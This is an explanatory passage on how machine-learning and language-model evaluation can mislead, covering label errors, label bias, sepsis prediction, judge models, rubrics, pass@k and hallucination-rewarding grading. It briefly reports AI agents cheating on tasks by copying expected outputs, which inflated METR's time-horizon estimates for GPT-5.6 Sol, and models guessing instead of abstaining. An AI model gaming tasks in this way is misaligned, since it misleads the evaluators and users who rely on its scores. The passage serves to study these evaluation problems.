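Calibrated scores let a hospital work out its threshold directly. Suppose a miss is *c* times as harmful as a false alarm. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected harm of flagging is 1 − *p* and the expected harm of clearing is *c* × *p*, so flagging does less harm when *p* is above 1/(1 + *c*). If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the hospital should flag everyone with a risk above 2%. With badly calibrated scores, the same rule would flag the wrong people. *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction, describes calibration as often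 overlooked, and *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* warns that a poorly calibrated model can do harm even when its AUC looks excellent.

### Test labels that are wrong or incomplete

All of these measures are calculated as if the labels were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They obtained a model's probabilities for examples outside its training data, and flagged those whose recorded label looked unlikely compared with another class. They then had five online workers review each flagged example, but used only a sample from the two test sets with the most flags. They counted a recorded label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose only that label.

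On average, the workers rejected the label in 51% of the flagged cases. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. These rates are minimums because nobody reviewed the examples the method did not flag.

The team found 2,916 label errors among the 50,000 test photographs (5.8%) in ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers. The workers agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 of these photographs. A majority saw both the recorded class and the suggested one in 597, and neither in 293. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

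Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked overall. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. A 6% increase in the prevalence of such images would have put the small network ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50. Labellers probably made similar mistakes in the training and test sets, and a larger network can learn those mistakes along with the classes.

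Researchers had already begun to relabel ImageNet with several labels per image. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had annotators choose all the fitting labels for 10,000 photographs from a shortlist, whereas the original annotators had only confirmed or rejected one proposed label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gathered label suggestions from 19 models and had people assess them together. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that a later check of models' remaining mistakes on images with several labels found that nearly half were valid alternatives.

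Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough relabelling so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "computer mouse", shows a mouse, but also a keyboard, a desk, a phone and several other objects that have their own classes. The original label often came from the search term used to find the picture, so a model could name the most prominent object and still be marked wrong.

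The 12% and the earlier 5.8% use different definitions of error. Northcutt and colleagues included images where workers saw both classes, while Volkov and colleagues counted a label as wrong only if the object was absent. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which surveys earlier relabelling projects, cites an estimate of about 20%. A label error rate should therefore be reported with its definition of "error".

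A classifier's score can also stay almost the same when the labels change, even though different photographs count as correct. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used an earlier part of the relabelling, which covered 31,250 photographs. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 90.1% against the old labels and 90.0% against the new ones, but it was correct by both sets on only 84.4% of the photographs. On roughly 1,800 of them, it gave the old label that the new annotators had rejected. In some of these cases, EVA-02 and the original labellers may have independently confused classes that look alike, such as two nearly identical snakes. In others, EVA-02 probably learned the original labellers' habits in training.

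### Disagreement without a mistake

Careful annotators can also disagree. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and at first asked them to label every listed object in a picture. The answers depended on how hard each person looked, because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context. The team then asked only for objects that stand out at first viewing. They also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and they introduced separate tags for toys and reflections so that evaluators could treat them differently.

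These decisions change a model's accuracy without changing any of its answers. Some disagreement remains even after they are made, since people notice different things. When the team reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators, the annotators adopted or added the model's answer about half the time and left their own unchanged the rest of the time.

Chest X-ray labels extracted from radiologists' reports can also be wrong, because radiologists leave some findings out of their reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in ChestX-ray14, a large public dataset, came from such reports and that nobody verified them image by image. To reduce this problem, the study repeated its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung on the image.

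### When the label measures the wrong thing

Even a perfectly recorded label can be a poor target. US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used product that predicted each patient's future health care costs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Health systems spent less on Black patients because access to care was unequal, so a lower predicted cost did not mean a healthier patient. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

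Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has trouble getting appointments and so costs $6,000 a year instead of $10,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly makes no error against its labels, but it ranks the patient with worse access as needing less help. SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, says the real product predicted costs accurately, so a conventional accuracy test probably would not have revealed the problem. Researchers had to compare the scores with a separate measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

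Researchers call this label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now includes a question for developers about whether the quantity they predict is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects which patients a program selects.

A sepsis prediction model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, had a similar weakness. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic developed the model using billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis. Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.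 The model was therefore learning to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although it was meant to alert them before they did.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the official ones and left out scores that came after clinicians had already acted. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those 6,971 stays involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. These counts imply an accuracy of about 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate.

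Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's own analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Because the Michigan test changed the labels as well as the hospital, the fall in AUC alone does not show how much worse the model performed on new patients.

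Official definitions of sepsis differ too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals, without showing its scores to clinicians. They then checked the same scores against three definitions, designed for clinical research, for reporting hospital quality and for public health surveillance:

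| Definition | Cases of sepsis | AUC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (Sepsis-3) | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Hospital quality (SEP-1) | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Surveillance (ASE) | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The last column summarises the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity across thresholds. Unlike the AUC, it usually falls when cases are rarer. The model scores highest on the hospital-quality definition by one measure and on the research definition by the other. Both definitions have legitimate uses, so the hospital has to decide which kind of sepsis it wants to catch before it can judge how well the alerts work.

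### Results that do not carry over

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it meets in use. Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems:

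| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version outperformed it at every one. But thresholds did not transfer between sites, even after each site had adjusted the model. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, mainly because sepsis was much less common among its patients.

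The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable during the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Clinicians at all four systems saw the alerts, which may have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the sepsis labels depend on. That could make the model look more accurate than it is. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores, and still obtained an AUC of 0.89 on the research definition. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, an early sign that a clinician suspects sepsis. It was also 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two thirds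 of all visits, the patient went home from that department, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily give many of them low scores, which raises the overall AUC without helping doctors decide about sicker patients.

Performance can vary just as much between groups within one test set. A well-documented case of shortcut learning is the use of chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the collapsed-lung X-rays it examined showed a drain, and that performance was far worse on those without one. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier, on collapses of several sizes. CheXNet did poorly on every size when there was no drain and notably better when there was one.

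Suppose 80 of the 100 collapsed lungs in the earlier example already have a drain. The software could catch 78 of those and 12 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity would still be 90%, but it would be 60% for patients without a drain.

Drains can also create an apparent difference in a classifier's performance between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a classifier's performance on collapsed lungs differed significantly between men and women, who had drains at different rates. When the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference was no longer significant, which suggests that the shortcut caused much of it. Testing for this is difficult because many datasets do not record drains. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), researchers had to train a second classifier to find the drains in one large dataset, and then discarded the images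 on which it was uncertain. They had only 60 balanced images to test the second classifier on, and its AUC was 0.84, so its mistakes could affect the check for the shortcut.

### Language models as classifiers

Evaluators can measure a language model's accuracy only if they can tell which class it chose, so they usually write the instructions to ensure this. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a prompt that lists the 1,000 ImageNet classes and instructs the model to return exactly one name and nothing else, guessing if unsure.

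Models do not always comply. Kisel and colleagues gave similar lists to several models that accept both images and text. Some answers were not on the list, and earlier researchers had counted these as wrong. Kisel and colleagues converted each one into an embedding and replaced it with the class whose embedding was nearest. They also let the models name the object without a list and matched those answers in the same way. The table gives accuracy against the original labels:

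| Model | List, unlisted answers wrong | List, nearest class | No list, nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

The first two columns use the same model answers and differ only in the matching, yet LLaVA-OneVision gains nine percentage points. So Raschka's point about two evaluators holds for a language model only if the evaluators also agree on how to turn its text into a class. The matching also makes mistakes. For Qwen3-VL, it found a correct class for only about 39% of the unlisted answers.

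Many evaluators avoid the problem with multiple-choice questions, but these make the task easier. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 classes. Accuracy also depends on how the wrong options are chosen. Kisel and colleagues found that it was 10% to 15% lower when they used options that a trained classifier tends to confuse with the right one than when they picked options at random.

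Sampling is another source of variation. In the 2025 study with the strict prompt, Llama 4 Scout always took the most likely token, but Gemini 2.0 Flash ran at a temperature of 1, with one answer per image. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6. It will always be right if it takes the most likely answer, but only 60% of the time if it samples. Sampling helps on images where the most likely answer is wrong. Differences in these settings can therefore affect a comparison between models.

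Trained classifiers were more accurate on ImageNet than GPT models in both 2026 comparisons, although the size of their lead depended on the labels. Using the old labels, Kisel and colleagues measured 90.1% for EVA-02 and 76.4% for GPT-4o. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.4% and EVA-02's hardly changed, so the gap shrank from about 14 points to 8. Volkov and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4 on all 1,000 classes. Its accuracy rose from 72.5% with the old labels to 77.6% with the new ones, compared with 91.4% for EVA-02. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o scores are not directly comparable, because the later test included many animal species that the earlier one had left out as too hard to label.

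The trained classifiers had an advantage because they learned from ImageNet's training images, while the language models received only the class names. On single-class photographs whose old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 got 46% correct and EVA-02 got 36%. Toys and drawings reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by two points, compared with ten for another trained classifier, EfficientNetV2. EVA-02 was still more accurate on those pictures, at 87% to GPT-5.4's 76%. The new labels may also favour some models slightly, because annotators could see model predictions while they worked. All these results concern photographs, so the ranking may be different for text.

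A model's average accuracy across many findings in medical images can hide its failure on one of them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* found this in both general-purpose and medically adapted models. To compare demographic groups fairly, the researchers gave each group the same mix of findings and labels. Otherwise, a model could appear worse for one group only because that group's X-rays contain more of the findings the model handles badly.

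## How is quality measured when many answers are acceptable?

Evaluators can use a label to check a yes-or-no answer about whether a lung has collapsed, but a drafted report has too many acceptable versions to list. Instead, they compare the draft with a report they trust, ask people or other models which of two drafts is better, grade the draft against a list of criteria, or run an automatic check. Any of these methods can give a bad report a high score or a good one a low score.

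### Overlap with a reference text

Exact match, the strictest comparison, works only when an answer has one standard form. A character-by-character comparison of Raschka's example answers, "Madison" and "The capital is Madison", would find a mismatch, although either could be correct. Overlap metrics are more lenient. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures what share of an output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference the output covers.

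Suppose the reference is "The patient has no fever". Two candidate sentences compare with it as follows:

| Candidate | True? | Words shared | Two-word sequences shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has a fever | No | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| The patient is afebrile | Yes | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

The false sentence scores higher on both counts because one small word is enough to reverse the meaning, while "afebrile", the medical term for "without fever", doesn't appear in the reference. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, object that researchers routinely treat BLEU and ROUGE scores as evidence that a text preserves meaning. Raschka considers overlap useful when the wording matters, but warns that it can reward copying in summaries and explanations.

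Adding more references helps a little. If a second reference read "The patient is afebrile", the true sentence would match it completely. But the report in the earlier example had about 10¹⁵ acceptable versions, and no hospital could supply more than a handful. Evaluators can also compare embeddings, which tend to be similar for synonyms. But embeddings are often similar for sentences that differ only by a negation, so comparing them can repeat the original mistake.

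*RadMatch*, the method described earlier for grading drafted reports, compares findings instead of words. It would count "no fever" and "afebrile" as the same finding, and "fever" as a contradiction. The result still depends on what the radiologist chose to write down, as with the calcium deposits in the earlier example.

### Perplexity and distances between sets of images

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. If a model gives two successive tokens of a radiologist's report probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the average loss is 1.39 nats and the perplexity is 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

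Perplexity is a good measure of how closely a model fits a body of text, and developers use it for that during pretraining. Lower perplexity is better, but it does not always mean more truthful text. In the earlier example with three good continuations, the model that was wrong one time in twenty had a perplexity of about 3.1, while the one that mostly used the first continuation and was never wrong had a perplexity of about 4.4. Raschka also notes that two models with similar perplexity can behave differently as assistants after post-training.

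For images, a common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Evaluators run both sets through an existing image classifier and record a long list of numbers from inside the network for each picture. They then compare the average and the spread of these numbers. With only one number per picture, the formula would be

(μ_real − μ_gen)² + (σ_real − σ_gen)²,

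where μ is the mean of a set and σ its standard deviation.

Suppose real chest X-rays have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose pictures have a mean of 12 and the same standard deviation is at a distance of 4 from the real X-rays. A generator that makes the same picture every time, with a value of 10, is also at a distance of 4, so the score doesn't distinguish making the wrong kind of picture from having no variety. Some researchers therefore report fidelity and variety as separate numbers.

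A generator that only copied real X-rays could get a distance near zero. The distance also compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular image matches its description. Swapping the descriptions "collapsed lung" and "normal" throughout the generated set would leave the distance unchanged.

### Votes between two answers

People can often say which of two answers they prefer without defining what makes an answer good. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, collects these preferences on a large scale. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Excluding ties, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model rated 400 points above should win about 91%.

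These ratings can rank hundreds of models, including pairs that were never compared directly. But they are relative, and Raschka stresses that winning a comparison does not prove that an answer is good enough to use. If two drafts both miss a collapsed lung, the better-written one can still win.

Visitors who ask a medical question usually can't check the answer, so length, tone and layout may influence their votes. The site responded with "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the formula as separate terms and removes their estimated effect from the ratings. This works well when the extra length is padding, but it may also remove some deserved credit from longer answers that contain a warning the shorter ones lack.

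*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few large developers had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Some of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which also had models on the site.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators replied that their rules for testing before release were public and open to every developer, and that such tests help developers find the version people like best. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the top one tends to select both a better model and a rating inflated by chance. New votes on the released model would correct for that inflation.

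The paper also found unequal access to data. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received about 30% combined. Developers can use this data to train their models to suit the preferences of the site's visitors. In one experiment, training on it more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test, but a judge model picked the winners, so the effect on visitors' votes may be smaller.

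### Judge models

A judge model can compare thousands of answers in the time a radiologist needs for a few. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

They also measured two biases in models used as judges. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and an early version of Claude in only 24%. To test whether the judges preferred longer answers, they took answers that contained a list and added reworded copies of the items. The padding misled GPT-4 in about 9% of trials, but GPT-3.5 and the early Claude in about 91%. All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures are better evidence that such biases exist than of their size in current judges.

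Evaluators can deal with the effect of presentation order by running every comparison in both orders and counting a reversed verdict as a tie. This doesn't remove a preference for longer answers. If two drafters write equally good reports but the judge prefers the longer report 60% of the time, the drafter who writes longer reports will win 60% of the comparisons. Adding more films to the test would make that figure more precise without correcting the bias.

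Errors that favour neither side are easier to correct. Suppose radiologists would prefer drafter A's report 60% of the time, and the judge's choice matches theirs in 80% of cases, whichever report they prefer. A's measured win rate will be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. An evaluator who knows the 80% agreement rate can calculate the 60% from the measured 56%.

To learn that figure, the evaluator needs radiologists' verdicts on a sample. Raschka recommends doing this check before any large evaluation and measuring agreement separately for each criterion. A judge may agree with people about writing quality but be unreliable at assessing mathematics or whether a citation supports a claim. The human verdicts also need checking, because reviewers can overlook errors or favour a familiar style.

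### Rubrics

Raschka imagines three summaries of a technical report. One is accurate but omits the main limitation. Another covers everything but uses five bullet points instead of the three requested. The third is concise and well organised but gets a number wrong. A single verdict doesn't show these differences, but a rubric can by giving each quality its own criterion.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to grade responses to 5,000 conversations about health. The rubrics, which 262 physicians helped create, contain 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for undesirable content. A judge model marks which criteria a response meets, and the response's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

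A similar rubric for the X-ray report might give 10 points for the collapsed lung and 3 points for each of ten lesser findings, for a maximum of 40. A draft that included all ten lesser findings but missed the collapsed lung would score 30/40, or 75%. A draft that reported the collapsed lung and five lesser findings would score only 25/40, or 62.5%, even though its omissions are probably less dangerous. Raschka therefore prefers to score each criterion separately and add checks that fail any answer with a serious error. Whoever writes the rubric then has to decide in advance which errors are serious for this patient.

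Such a rubric can also favour long answers, because most of the points here are for including something. Physicians may also disagree about the criteria. OpenAI released HealthBench Consensus, a version with 34 criteria that several physicians validated. These criteria have broader support, but they leave out most of the detail in a rubric written for a particular conversation.

### Automatic checks and repeated attempts

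When software can check an answer, evaluators often let the model try several times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For a success rate of 0.2 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89.

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they usually generate *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain at least one correct answer. Using *c*/*n* in place of *p* in the formula would bias the estimate. With 20 answers, four of them correct, 8,008 of the 184,756 possible groups of ten contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 0.96. The formula with *p* = 4/20 would give 0.89.

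The ranking of two models can depend on how many attempts they get at each task. Suppose model A has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while model B always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt, B leads by 30% to 20%. With ten attempts, if one success is enough, A leads by 89% to 30%. A programmer who can run tests on all ten answers may do better with A. A radiologist who receives one draft would do better with B, and has no software that could pick out the good draft from several.

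Automatic checks can also reject good answers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code and succeeds if the result passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

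The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the remaining problems is probably lower, because OpenAI audited the problems that models had trouble with. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores without improving skill. A model's score could therefore be too low on some problems and too high on others.

Tests can also be too permissive, because a program may pass them and still let an attacker in. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a finding that code-generating systems with high pass@k scores introduced security weaknesses in nearly 40% of their solutions.

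Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run that a model passes by cheating, for instance by finding the expected output and copying it. Suppose a model succeeds without cheating in 30 of 100 runs, cheats in 40 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 50% if they discard those runs.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, had to decide how to count cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The lowest figure presumably comes from counting cheating as failure, and the highest from counting it as success. Neither figure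 measures how often the model could have completed those tasks honestly.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer gets one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets zero. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test with four options per question, where a random guess scores 0.25 points on average.

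Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training in large part because benchmarks rarely give credit for answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave none. In the other, WildBench, a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

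Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, so a change that reduces false statements can appear to make a model worse. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and has an error rate above three quarters. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

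They propose penalising errors and telling the model the penalty in the question. For a chosen threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Giving *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

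The table applies four penalties to two invented models on 100 questions. One answers everything and gets 60 right. The other gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the remaining 45.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Always answers | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 5 |

Several school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties for wrong answers, and students know the rule when they decide whether to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to add stated penalties to the main benchmarks, because developers may ignore a separate hallucination test if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

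They tried the idea on four leading models from late 2025, together with a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. Each cell below gives the average score without this check, followed by the score with it, as reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*:

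| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowers the accuracy of all four models but improves their scores once errors carry a penalty, even when the models don't know about the penalty. Stating the rule also raised every model's score without the check, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

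A stated threshold is useful only if models act on it, and small models may not. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

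Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their estimate of being right stayed the same. In the worst case, a model did this on 40% of questions. Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

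The four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the problem may be less severe in larger systems. But Moon cites earlier work in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. A high abstention rate can therefore reflect the wording of the instructions more than the model's judgement. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold and which questions it answers.

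Developers could also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the result into a calibrated probability, and used a separate rule to determine whether to release the answer. Under this rule, raising the threshold can never release more answers. However, the calibration, like the sepsis thresholds, did not transfer well. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line.

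Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object in *Incentives or Ontology?* that no grading scheme can remove the cause of hallucinations. They argue that a transformer continues text from statistical associations and has no internal representation of what it does or doesn't know. In their view, training might teach the model to write "I don't know" in familiar situations, but the model still could not recognise when it lacked the facts. As evidence, they cite their own earlier experiments with an external program that checks claims against a structured database and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers.

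Such a filter would stop false answers whatever their cause, so its success does not show that incentives have little effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining during training could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may make guesses less frequent, and Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to pretraining and do not blame grading alone. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a model has enough information about its own errors to abstain when it should. In the studies mentioned earlier, researchers detected false statements from a model's internal activity, which suggests that it has some of this information.

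Kalai and colleagues also argue that higher accuracy alone cannot solve the problem, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. But they acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that the right penalty depends on the situation. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift.

The rule is also awkward for long answers. Suppose a report contains 20 independent statements, and the drafter has a 97% chance of being right about each. The chance that the whole report is correct is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With a threshold of 0.75 for the whole report, the drafter would write nothing, but with the same threshold for each statement, it could include all 20. A useful drafter could also leave out one doubtful finding or say that it is uncertain, and grading the report only as correct, wrong or "I don't know" does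 not account well for either option.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A benchmark called "medical reasoning" might mostly measure memory for textbook facts, even if its answer key has no errors. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s because qualities such as intelligence cannot be observed directly.

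In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators follow social scientists and explicitly define a broad concept, such as "report quality", before choosing a test for it. For the report drafter, they might define quality as giving the treating doctor every finding that could change the patient's care, with no false ones. They could then use a rubric to score reports against this definition. If the scores look wrong, critics can ask whether the problem is in the definition or the rubric.

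*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators often don't define the concept they are measuring. Some ask people to label examples according to the labelers' own unstated ideas, then train a classifier on the labels. The classifier may reproduce the labels accurately even though no one has decided what "hateful" or "empathetic" means.

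One study tested whether language models could help write definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. One method used a single prompt, and another simulated a literature review and a discussion among experts. For each concept, one human expert rated the two resulting definitions and a structured version of a published one. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric received the lowest score for clarity, 1 out of 5. For digital empathy, the single prompt scored 4, the published definition 2 and the simulated discussion 1. With only one judge per concept, these scores are weak evidence of which method is better, but they suggest that a clear definition is hard to write even with published work to draw on.

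*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that poor definitions, unrepresentative tasks and weak statistics often undermined the conclusions. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or an easier sample of questions.

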